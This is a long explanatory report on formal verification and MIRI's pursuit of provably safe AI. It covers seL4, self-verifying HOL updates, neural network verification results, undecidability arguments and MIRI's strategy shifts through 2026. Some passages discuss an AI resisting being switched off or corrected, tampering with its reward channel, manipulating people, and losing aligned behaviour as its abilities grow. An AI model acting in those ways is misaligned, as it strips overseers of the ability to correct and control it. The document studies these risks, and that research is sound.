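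Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe three versions of the seL4 kernel: an abstract specification of what it does, a more detailed design of how it does it, and a fast implementation in C. They proved that the C program does only what the design allows, and that the design does only what the specification allows. Anything they prove about the short specification therefore holds for the longer C program. They used this to prove, for example, that seL4 enforces its rules about which programs may change which data.

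The seL4 team finished the main proof in July 2009 and has had to update it ever since. One improvement to seL4's scheduler needed a new invariant, that every task in the ready queue can run. Proving the new version correct took nine person-months. At that rate, the million code changes that Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined would take 750,000 person-years, so the institute's plan only makes sense if the AI does most of the proving. By 2014 the proofs and specifications came to 480,000 lines. seL4's *Fact Sheet* now gives 1.3 million lines of proof and reports no violation of a verified property since 2009.

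The proofs still depend on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists:

- The hardware works as its formal model predicts, and the handwritten assembly code is correct.
- The 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel leave it in a proper initial state.
- No device overwrites the kernel by writing to memory without going through the processor.
- The axioms of the logic are consistent, and the proof checker works.

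The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, was correct. On some processors, the team no longer needs this assumption because it now verifies the compiler's output.

A proof can also miss a problem that the specification leaves out. The seL4 team proved that the kernel can keep one program's secrets from another, but only for the channels in their model of the hardware, which does not include time. A program can sometimes work out a secret by measuring how long an operation takes, as in the Spectre and Meltdown attacks on processors. In June 2026, Sison was still working on a proof that seL4 can prevent such leaks (*Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, 2026).

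Proving even a weak theorem about ordinary software can rule out security bugs. Chlipala, in *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, takes the example of a program that finds the shortest path through a network of points. One could prove that it returns a shortest path, that it returns some path, or only that every point it lists exists. A buffer overflow, a common bug that lets an attacker take control by sending too much data, would make all three theorems false, so proving even the weakest one rules out the bug. A friendliness proof would lack this advantage, because a weak theorem about an AI, such as that it never crashes, can also be true of an AI with a terrible goal.

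### A program that may replace its own safeguards

seL4 does not rewrite itself. MIRI's closest approach to verifying a program that does was the work on HOL that so impressed Open Philanthropy's outside reviewer. HOL is a formal logic, and HOL4 is a program that checks proofs in it. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, wanted HOL4 to be able to conclude that a statement is true from the fact that it has a proof.

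They did this by keeping two copies of the logic apart. Outer HOL is the logic that HOL4 uses, and inner HOL is a description of the same logic that outer HOL can reason about. The method has three steps:

1. Earlier work by Kumar and others had proved in outer HOL that whatever inner HOL proves is true under every interpretation of its symbols that satisfies its axioms.
2. Fallenstein and Kumar's software builds an interpretation in which each inner symbol means the same as its outer counterpart, and produces a proof that the meanings match.
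3. So if inner HOL proves a statement, the statement is true under that interpretation, and therefore true in outer HOL.

Higher-order logic (HOL) cannot prove its own consistency without an extra assumption, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The proof therefore assumes that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which is an infinite size so large that the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists.

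One example is an operating system that can install new versions of itself but must never overwrite a certain file. A cautious design accepts an update only if it leaves the proof checker unchanged and comes with a proof that the new version is safe. The designers then have to justify the checker only once. A more flexible design lets updates change the checker too. Each version must then rely on proofs about later versions that will themselves rely on proofs, which leads back to the Löbian obstacle.

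To get around it, Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the method with the unspecified number κ from 2013. Let Safe(*t*, *v*) mean that version *v*, and whatever versions it leads to, behave safely for *t* updates. The system installs *v* only if it has a proof of the following statement:

for every *t*, if there are *t* inaccessible sizes, one above another, then Safe(*t*, *v*).

Trusting this proof uses up one inaccessible size, so someone who assumes *t* + 1 of them can conclude Safe(*t*, *v*). Installing *v* also uses up one update, so the old version satisfies Safe(*t* + 1), given *t* + 1 sizes. This is the same statement it required of the new version. Because each step uses one size and one update, every version can require the same kind of proof from the next. People outside the system have to assume that there are *t* such sizes for every *t*, which follows from a stronger assumption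 that set theorists also use, the existence of a Mahlo cardinal.

HOL4 could thus prove that any update meeting this demand is safe, under whatever definition of "safe" it was given. Fallenstein and Kumar didn't give a realistic definition. Safe(*t*, *v*) is a placeholder in their paper, and the concrete example they suggest is "*v* is not *t* + 1". They left building a self-modifying, self-verifying system to future work. The Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* records a grant of $36,750 to Kumar for a project to put the same method into toy agents in a simulated setting called Botworld, partly to find out how far the theory was from working code. In slides from January 2017, Kumar called proofs for AI "premature" because the specifications were still unclear.

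Fallenstein and Kumar describe Milawa, a theorem prover that can replace its own proof checker once it has a proof that the new checker accepts only statements the old one could also have proved. This avoids the Löbian obstacle because the old checker has to show only that the new one's theorems are provable, not that they are true. The approach works because a proof checker only has to accept proofs, whereas an AI that acts in the world has no equally simple standard for its successor to meet.

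### How bounds on a network become loose

A verifier for a neural network usually starts with a range of possible inputs and tries to prove that every output in response is acceptable. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Suppose a tiny network computes

ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁),

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ can each be anything from −0.1 to 0.1. The fastest way to bound the output is term by term. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ is at most 0.2, so the first term is at most 0.2. The same goes for the second term, so the output is at most 0.4.

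This bound is correct but too loose. The two differences are opposites, so when one is positive, the other is negative and its ReLU gives 0. The true maximum is 0.2. The term-by-term method misses this because it treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same inputs.

The error grows with depth. Take many such pairs of inputs, feed the outputs in pairs into a second layer that does the same calculation, and continue in this way. The true maximum stays at 0.2 in every layer, since two numbers between 0 and 0.2 never differ by more than 0.2. But the term-by-term bound doubles each time:

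| Layers | True maximum | Term-by-term bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 204.8 |

If the specification requires the output to stay below 1, the network meets it at every depth, but this method can't prove it beyond two layers.

Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, the second term is 0 and the output is at most 0.2. The other case gives the same bound. But with *n* such choices there can be 2ⁿ combinations of cases, and the ten-layer network has 1,023 choices. Good verifiers therefore first track how each unit depends on the inputs, which gives tighter bounds, and split only where the bounds are still too loose.

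Deciding exactly whether a ReLU network can violate such a specification is NP-complete. A fast method for it would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems with no known fast method, such as 3-SAT, a kind of logic puzzle. This does not show that exact verification must take exponential time, because whether fast methods exist for these problems is the open question of P versus NP.

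### The 2026 verification competition

Neural network verifiers compete every year on shared problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the round that ended in July 2026. Its main track had 3,373 questions, each with a network, a specification and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving that the specification held in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up settled nearly as many. Its two developers had Anthropic's Claude write the program over two months.

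The overall figure combines very different problems:

| Network | Adjustable numbers | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | The advised turn follows set rules | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Filters for questions to chatbots | 4,000 | Rewording a question doesn't change its label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet picture classifier | 3.6 million | Slight changes to a picture don't change its label | 139 | 38 | 23 |
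| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The same | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 picture classifier | 138 million | The same, for changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Progress on the first row has been considerable. When researchers first verified the aircraft networks, some questions took days and some never finished, while the 2026 limit was about two minutes per question. A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every question about the largest network, but left 77 of 200 open for transformers about two thousand times smaller. The competition's transformers have only two or three layers. Today's language models use the same basic design but have billions of adjustable numbers.

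The chatbot filters come closest to the behaviour of a language system. Some are meant to recognise when a user asks whether the chatbot is human, so that it can answer truthfully. To build the specification, researchers reworded each question in many ways, used a language model to turn the versions into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier then checks every point in the box. But a wording that nobody tried may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. Even inside the boxes, 61% of the questions had a counterexample, although the designers had trained the filters to resist such changes.

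Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list a picture classifier trained to withstand slight changes to its input. It classified 83.5% of its test pictures correctly and was proven robust on 66.0%. A network of the same design, trained for changes four times as large, classified 57.2% correctly and was proven robust on 35.5%.

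These results are also less reliable than the proof of seL4, because the competition doesn't yet require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94 that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. The designers of that set had removed most questions with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may therefore not reveal when a verifier reports proofs it hasn't found. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while real computers round their results, which can matter when an output is very close to the limit.

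These specifications all concern a network's outputs for a given range of inputs. None describes what the network is trying to do. To write one that did, researchers would have to find something in the network that counts as its goal.

### Compact proofs

Most verifiers treat a network as a series of arithmetic operations. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs of a network's performance by first working out how the network does its task. They trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

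The networks turned out to work in a simple way. They give each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and then copy the number with the most weight. The order of the four numbers hardly matters. A proof that uses these facts can check a small set of simplified inputs and limit how far the others could differ from them. Gross and colleagues compared how much calculation different proofs needed with how much accuracy they guaranteed:

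| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Simplified inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| A shorter proof that uses more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Shorter proofs lose much more, for a reason similar to the slack in the ReLU example. Besides the parts that do the copying, each network contains small leftover numbers with no pattern that anyone could find. These barely affect the answer in practice, but a proof that doesn't analyse them has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. Across several parts of a network, the worst-case error can grow until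 the guarantee is useless. Gross and colleagues call this a key challenge, though their networks had only one layer.

The guarantee also covers only average accuracy, which would not be enough for a friendliness proof. A network with 95.3% guaranteed accuracy could still be wrong on almost 800,000 inputs, and the proof doesn't show which ones.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites follow-up work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). It treats compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations, since a more faithful explanation of a network gives a better guarantee from a shorter proof. This use doesn't depend on proving a large model safe.

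### What undecidability rules out

Some writers argue that verifying an AI's alignment is impossible in principle, based on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no single method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

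*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which applies to friendliness as follows. Suppose a method could recognise every friendly program, and suppose that a program that never produces any output doesn't count as friendly. For any program X, one can build a new program that runs X, discards any output, and then behaves like a program known to be friendly. The new program is friendly if X eventually stops, but if X runs forever, it never produces any output and so is not friendly. The method could therefore determine, for every program X, whether it ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. If a program that never produces any output does count as friendly, the same argument works with a program known to be unfriendly in place of the friendly one.

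Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to AI models and conclude that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. They don't think this rules out proof. They argue that designers should build alignment into an AI's architecture instead of adding it to an arbitrary model afterwards, and should ensure that the AI always stops after a finite number of steps.

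Even when no method can decide whether every program has a given property, it may still be possible to prove that a particular program has it. Yudkowsky had earlier made this point using chips that multiply, and *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) likewise cautions that undecidability in general leaves particular cases open. No method can decide for every program whether it enforces seL4's security rules, but the Sydney group proved that seL4 does, because they had designed it with the proof in mind.

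The main obstacles to verifying trained networks are the time it takes and the difficulty of writing the specification, rather than Rice's theorem. The theorem applies to programs that may run forever and use unlimited memory, but one pass through a ReLU network always finishes. A verifier with enough time can therefore determine whether any input in a given range produces an output that violates a precise numerical limit. An AI that runs a network repeatedly and stores its notes in an ever-growing memory is closer to what the theorem covers.

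The theorem means that a self-modifying AI could not have a test that gives the right answer for every possible successor. It could still require a proof for each successor, as Fallenstein and Kumar's operating system does, but it would then reject some safe ones. If the most capable successors were trained networks that nobody could prove safe, it would have to reject those too.

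## The institute's plans, staff and publications, 2013 to 2026

MIRI's plans, budgets and staff lists show how much effort it put into the mathematics for proving an AI Friendly and when it turned to other work, but not whether the mathematics was sound. An institute can drop a correct theory for lack of time or keep funding a mistaken one.

### From one researcher to three

From 2006 until early 2013 the institute did more outreach than research. In April 2013, MIRI (2013) announced that it would cut back on outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. Groups at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to warn the public about AI, with a prestige that MIRI could not match. Mathematics was also easier to share, because a mathematician can start on an exact problem without agreeing with MIRI's views about AI. MIRI separated its "math problems", such as the Löbian obstacle, from "philosophy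 problems" that nobody could yet state exactly, such as what people would want if they knew more. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI's posting it.

MIRI hoped that the philosophical problems would eventually become mathematical ones. Meanwhile, it worked on the questions it could already state precisely, which were not necessarily the most important.

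At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher. Much of the year's work came from five workshops, which 35 researchers attended. Most were under 30, and three held a university post of assistant professor or higher. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser judged that the institute had produced about as much public Friendly AI research that year as in the previous thirteen years combined. He added that Yudkowsky alone had done far more in those years without publishing it. The workshops led to less independent work by outsiders than Muehlhauser had hoped.

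MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) called Friendly AI research "highly tractable" and set a goal of raising $1.7 million that year. Two new researchers had joined the institute. No other institution offered full-time jobs in the field, so about three people worldwide worked in it professionally.

### Half the team turns to machine learning

In May 2016, MIRI (2016) announced that half its team would shift for at least a year to studying the possibility that techniques like those of then-current machine learning would lead to AGI. It cited recent progress in deep learning as the reason. *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* treats this as a pessimistic scenario, in which there might also be little time for safety research.

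*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out a new agenda of eight problems, most of them closer to engineering than the Löbian obstacle. For example, a classifier trained on pictures of tanks taken on cloudy days and pictures without tanks taken on sunny days should detect that its training doesn't settle how to label a tank in sunshine, and ask. A system that makes more burritos after being shown 100 of them should not make tiny ones, even if those are cheaper and still count as burritos. The paper grouped such problems under two difficulties: giving a system the right objective, and avoiding harm when the objective is not quite right. A friendliness proof would help with neither difficulty because it takes its specification as given.

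The rest of the team kept to the 2014 agenda, except for the part closest to a friendliness proof. That August, MIRI (2016) gave lower priority to Vingean reflection, the study of how an agent can trust a smarter successor. Soares wrote that the subject had seen no major theoretical breakthrough since late 2012, when Fallenstein devised the method that uses κ. Only Benja and Kaya Fallenstein still studied it, and only occasionally.

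When MIRI (2016) took questions online that October, its staff answered a joking question about friendliness proofs by explaining that they didn't generally think in terms of "proving the friendliness" of a system. They said they might prove something about a system's error rate under stated assumptions, but the main difficulty was working out what properties a safe system should have. MIRI had thus stopped talking about friendliness proofs years before its research shrank. At the time it was growing and planned for a research team of 13 to 17.

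The machine-learning agenda did not last. In *2017 in Review* (2018), MIRI explained that it had found these problems "less obviously tractable" than its others, and that the researchers working on them had moved on to other projects. MIRI thus cut back its attempt to adapt to trained networks before it cut back its older mathematical work.

### Research behind closed doors

According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), senior staff on average thought AGI was moderately more likely to arrive by 2035 than they had a year or two before, though they still saw a good chance that it would not. They cited growing investment and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the best human Go players without any great conceptual advance. They planned to explore some new lines of research and keep them private at least until the end of the year, in case the results helped other people build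 AGI faster.

Even MIRI's public mathematics was moving away from proof. Its researchers now used probability instead of provability in decision theory, because most of their recent progress on how an agent can trust its successors had come from probabilistic methods.

MIRI raised $5.85 million in 2017, just as its plans were changing. This was more than two and a half times the 2016 figure, and about 42% of it came in cryptocurrency. The institute began looking for software engineers who could test ideas by building them (MIRI 2017).

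MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) has the fullest public description of the private research, which grew out of ideas of Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. The research's most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's numbers during training, with something as widely useful but transparent from the start. The researchers also looked for parts of thinking that people could follow *as* thinking, and built software for experiments on alignment problems. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language that suits mathematical reasoning about programs. Soares warned that the new algorithms would not be sorting pictures of cats soon, and thought that anyone unexcited by logical induction would probably not be excited by this work either.

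If the project had succeeded, it might have produced capable systems that, unlike trained networks, had parts a theorem could refer to. This made it closer in spirit to the friendliness proof than the 2016 agenda had been, though MIRI did not present it as a search for such a proof.

Soares used two comparisons to explain why most of MIRI's research would now stay private. Interval arithmetic calculates with bounds instead of single numbers, so the square root of something between 4 and 9 is between 2 and 3. It makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, and publishing it would not speed up AI. Probability theory can't recognise a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares could not tell in advance whether MIRI's ideas would turn out to be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. He also reported that researchers thought more freely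 behind closed doors, and that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time. He expected the policy to make recruitment harder and to reduce useful criticism and donations.

Secrecy also made MIRI harder to judge. In 2016 Soares asked Open Philanthropy's reviewers to wait for the institute's track record, but two years later most of that record was not public.

In 2018 Soares mentioned that he had stumbled on a solution to the original tiling agents problem, a result that would bear directly on the old goal. He said a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". MIRI still called it forthcoming in May 2019, but did not include it among the major papers it listed for 2019 or the highlights it gave for 2020. Without the details, outsiders cannot tell whether Soares overcame the Löbian obstacle or found a version of the problem in which it does not arise.

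MIRI published scores for its public research, where 1 means limited progress, 3 modest and 5 sizable. The figures for 2018 come from MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019).

| Area of public research | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models of the world, including beliefs about mathematics | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Handing over to a successor or an AI | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

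The apparent decline in these scores partly reflects the secrecy. Scott Garrabrant, who led the work on agent foundations, had expected less of the 2018 research to be private when he forecast the scores. Trust in successors, in the bottom row, did better in 2016 and 2017 than in 2015, although MIRI had lowered its priority. 2018 was a poor year, but Sam Eisenstat still solved one version of the tiling problem for agents using logical induction.

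### "Largely failed"

By December 2019 MIRI had added eight research staff in two years, and a ninth was about to join, bringing the team to 20 (MIRI 2019). It planned to hire about ten more by the end of 2021. But Soares told donors that progress had been slower than expected. He wrote that he felt less confused every week, but that he had hoped for exciting results by then and had instead spent the time straightening out his own ideas.

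A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the private attempt to find a basis for safe AI that did not depend on gradient descent "has, at this point, largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. His statement did not cover agent foundations or friendliness proofs in general, and a staff member told a confused reader that MIRI was still pursuing its older research. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described the same news more mildly as "less concrete progress than we expected".

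Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Part of the problem was that the work was slow, and he thought it was not worth continuing if it would come too late to affect the first AGI systems. He and many colleagues still had some hope in the theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others explored new ideas. MIRI's leaders were no more hopeful about other people's approaches than before.

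Outsiders therefore know roughly what the researchers were looking for, but not which algorithms they tried, what their experiments showed or where they got stuck. Nobody outside the project can check whether it failed for a reason that would also make other attempts fail.

The public mathematical research continued. Garrabrant had developed Cartesian frames, a way to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were working on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when every hypothesis one can consider may be false. Both address the gap that the 2014 agenda had identified in theories that place the learner outside the world it studies.

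### Policy before research

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans while supporting, on a smaller scale, agent foundations and what remained of the 2017 research. In January 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. The staff had become less hopeful that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and some were more impressed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than they had expected to be. The public and politicians had also been more receptive than the staff expected. At a US Senate forum that MIRI's chief executive attended, Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. One staff member disagreed with the new priorities, arguing that research would be MIRI's greater strength in the longer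 run.

Later in 2024 the agent foundations researchers, including Garrabrant and Abram Demski, left MIRI. Its leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or sponsoring it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided to part ways. A staff member explained that the leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he was glad that the work existed. Supporters set up a network for the researchers, but it raised relatively little money for them, and individuals applied for grants separately. Demski went on to study tiling agents with other collaborators.

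At the end of that year MIRI told donors that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It was hiring for communications and for research on how governments could control AI, and was preparing the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. In autumn 2026, none of the six latest items on MIRI's updates page concerned the mathematics of agents. The six included a collection of Chinese government statements on AI governance, a news channel called AI StopWatch and an offer of 1,000 free copies of the book.

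### Why the research shrank

A shortage of money is the easiest explanation to test, and it fits badly.

| Year | Spending | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.65 million | Agent foundations |
| 2016 | $1.75 million | Agent foundations and, from May, machine learning |
| 2017 | just under $2.1 million | Agent foundations and private research |
| 2018 | just over $3.75 million | The same |
| 2019 | about $6 million | The same |
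| 2020 | $7.7 million | The same, until the change of course in December |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | Search for new plans |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | Policy and communications |

MIRI gave up on its largest project in the year it spent the most. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* lists reasons some donors may have held back, such as changes in US tax law and fewer matching offers. But according to Timelines Wiki, Open Philanthropy then made its largest grant to MIRI, $7.7 million over two years, and MIRI felt secure enough to skip its December 2020 fundraiser. Four years later it still had $16 million in reserve. Money did matter earlier, when donations in 2017 paid for rapid growth and made it easier to keep research private. The table shows that spending stayed above $5 million after the research shrank, so total spending is a poor guide to how much mathematics MIRI was doing.

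MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020, about two years before the release of ChatGPT, so the later opportunity for policy work cannot explain the initial cutback. The public's new interest in AI better explains why MIRI then turned to policy, and probably why, once devoted to policy, it no longer wanted a team of mathematicians.

Lack of time is the explanation that fits best, and MIRI cited it in 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2024. In the October 2016 question session, the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had already listed what would make him switch to other work: research that was going too slowly, too little time before game-changing AI, and little prospect of steering academia and industry towards the problem. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. On that estimate, a programme that needed another fifteen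 years would probably finish too late, even if all its theorems were correct.

This reason depends on how fast people expect both AI and the mathematics to advance. One supporter of the agent foundations team wanted its work kept ready for when AI could help with the research. Someone who expects such help could accept MIRI's forecast about AGI and still see a reason to continue the research.

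## What proponents and critics concluded in the 2020s

MIRI said its research was too slow, but did not say whether more time would have helped. Research can be slow because few people work on a hard problem, or because it is aimed at the wrong thing. From 2021, people who had led the research, continued it or argued against it published their own assessments.

### What Yudkowsky still asked for

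On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published the essay "Death with Dignity". The title was partly an April Fools' joke, but the pessimism was sincere. He thought humanity was very unlikely to survive advanced AI, and advised people to work for small improvements in the odds without counting on success. MIRI's researchers did not all share his degree of pessimism. Five who answered a survey the year before put the chance of AI going badly wrong at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

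In June 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long set of arguments that he called a "poorly organized list of individual rants". In MIRI's revised copy, he writes that he is not asking for "provable" alignment, for an AI with exactly human values, or for certainty that nobody will die. He would accept an AI that could do one engineering task big enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He didn't care what method achieved this. In 2012 he had written that "doom is guaranteed" for anyone who tried to get by without proofs about self-modification.

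Yudkowsky also thought the problem was solvable in principle. He thought people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work in practice. He compared this to the history of neural networks. Most researchers spent decades using a complicated function called the sigmoid, which worked badly in networks with many layers, before anyone discovered the much simpler ReLU and showed that it worked far better. Yudkowsky expected the first attempt at a safe superintelligence to rely on the equivalent of sigmoids, and he thought a failed attempt would leave nobody to try again.

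Yudkowsky still worried about self-modification. He expected that a sudden gain in an AI's abilities would break many of the invariants that had kept it safe, all at about the same time. But he no longer demanded a proof that this would not happen.

He had also changed his mind about what to build first. *AGI Ruin* considers two kinds of AI:

- One would want exactly what people would want if they knew more, as in coherent extrapolated volition, so they could safely let it act without being able to stop it. Yudkowsky thought this far too complicated for a first attempt.
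- The other would not share all of people's values but would let them correct it. He thought this less hopeless, though still unworkable. Since almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off, he compared it to training a system that has grasped arithmetic to believe that, as a special exception, 222 + 222 = 555.

By 2017, MIRI had made a limited, correctable system its first target and postponed extrapolated volition until a safer time. So Yudkowsky had come to think that the original Friendly AI was the wrong thing to build first. He still thought there was a truth about what people want, and that an AI might one day act on it.

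In the list, Yudkowsky also explains why he did not return to proofs. With current training methods, he wrote, nobody has a general way to put a particular property inside an AI or to check that it is there. Training can reward only what the system visibly does. Critics of the programme say similar things about trained networks, but many of them blame the theory, while Yudkowsky blames the networks.

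### A century of research

In 2022 Soares described a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly begin to work far outside the situations it was trained in, but its good behaviour does not carry over. Like Hubinger and colleagues, he used the invention of birth control as his example. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, he did not mention proof, but asked whether each line of research could keep an AI aimed at a chosen goal through such a change. He thought that even an AI that reliably filled the universe with diamond would be an enormous advance, and that people had "basically no idea" how to build one.

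By this standard, the work of Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy was among the little research aimed at the right problem. Soares thought that if it succeeded, people would better understand how to aim a mind at anything. He expected this to take a century at the previous decade's rate of progress, but added that early breakthroughs might speed up later ones, and that fifty people might do much better than the three to six then working this way.

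If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, fifty people could do in 6 to 12 years what three to six could do in a hundred. Research rarely scales that neatly, and fifty suitable people would have been hard to find. Still, the hundred-year estimate is for a tiny group, so it does not show that the mathematics would take a century however many people worked on it.

In 2022, Rob Bensinger, a MIRI employee, gave a similar account of Yudkowsky's and Soares's views, though neither had checked it. He said they thought the older research was producing some results, but too slowly to matter for human survival, and they knew of no other direction promising enough to replace it. When someone asked Yudkowsky in November 2021 how he would reassign the field's researchers, he first answered, "I don't know." He then mentioned a few ideas he could test in machine learning if he had a team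 he trusted to keep the results private.

The central sentence of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, which the critic segyges quotes in *Counting arguments and AI*, predicts that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding of AI. This prediction is about the kind of AI that companies were building, and does not cover an AI built on a mature theory of agents. One reader summarised the first step of the book's argument as the claim that no plan for alignment works even on paper. That would include MIRI's own plans, but it applies only to the plans people have now and leaves open what they could work out with more time.

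Both men, then, conclude mainly that the mathematics is too late. This does not settle whether the institute should ever have planned to build a Friendly AI itself. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, whose author had argued with Yudkowsky about that plan at the time, gives the likely defence that nobody could have known around 2013 how hard the problem was, so it was worth trying in case it turned out to be easy. This is a persuasive reason for doing the mathematics, but a weaker defence of the plan to build the AI, because some objections did not depend on how hard the mathematics was. Fox and Sotala, for example, had warned in 2013 that another group would probably build a powerful AI first.

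### Reasons to carry on

In March 2022 John Wentworth made a case for agent foundations that doesn't depend on anyone proving a whole AI safe. It starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure often stops being good once people try hard to raise it. A powerful AI would try very hard to raise whatever measure it was given, so a rough definition of what people want could fail badly. Wentworth wanted definitions that stay correct under this pressure, and thought a few already existed in mathematics.

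Wentworth hoped for definitions of goals and agents as robust as that of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose a secret number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and a guard wants to ensure that a machine's output reveals nothing about it. The guard might require zero covariance between the two, meaning that the output does not tend to rise or fall with the secret. A machine that outputs the square of the secret passes this test, because −1 and 1 both give 1, but anyone who sees an output of 0 knows the secret exactly. The mutual information here is about 0.92 bits. It is zero only when the output reveals nothing about the secret, so no machine could get round a test requiring zero mutual information by finding a cleverer code.

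This is a good reason to look for such definitions, but mutual information is a much simpler idea than a goal, and finding one definition does not show that the others exist. Wentworth mainly worked on the hypothesis that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so that people and an AI might share many of them. Soares thought that success would solve a large part of the problem, because people could then find a concept inside an unfamiliar mind. He doubted the hypothesis, but said he would feel more hopeful if there were a hundred unrelated projects of this kind. If each had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 87%.

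Kosoy's agenda uses learning theory, the mathematical study of how well learning procedures perform under stated conditions. She proposed assuming that learning algorithms with certain properties exist, then proving what a safe AI could do with them. This approach is closer to machine learning than the 2013 theorems were, because the agent learns about the world instead of acting only on proofs. Kosoy expected people to learn a great deal about alignment this way before anyone knew how to build general AI.

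She also disputed Yudkowsky's new order of work. A standard example of a limited task is to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and do nothing else. Kosoy pointed out that "nothing else" hides a great deal, since the AI has to know which side effects people would mind. By contrast, "the utility function of this agent" might have a short mathematical definition. Her proposal for finding it goes roughly as follows:

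1. The AI works out which programs the universe was already running before anyone switched the AI on.
2. It identifies the ones that behave like agents, which should include people.
3. It infers what those agents want, and helps them.

Under Kosoy's proposal, the AI would act on what people wanted before it existed, so it would gain nothing by manipulating or killing them. This neatly addresses the problem of an AI tampering with its reward channel. Yudkowsky replied that if people had utility functions and anyone knew what they were, extrapolated volition would be unnecessary. He thought the far harder problem was learning people's wishes from the limited choices they make in safe conditions, then applying those wishes to the much stranger options a superintelligence would have. Kosoy agreed that this was tricky and that "running" a program and "behaving like an agent" are hard to define,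 but she thought her theory could define both at least approximately.

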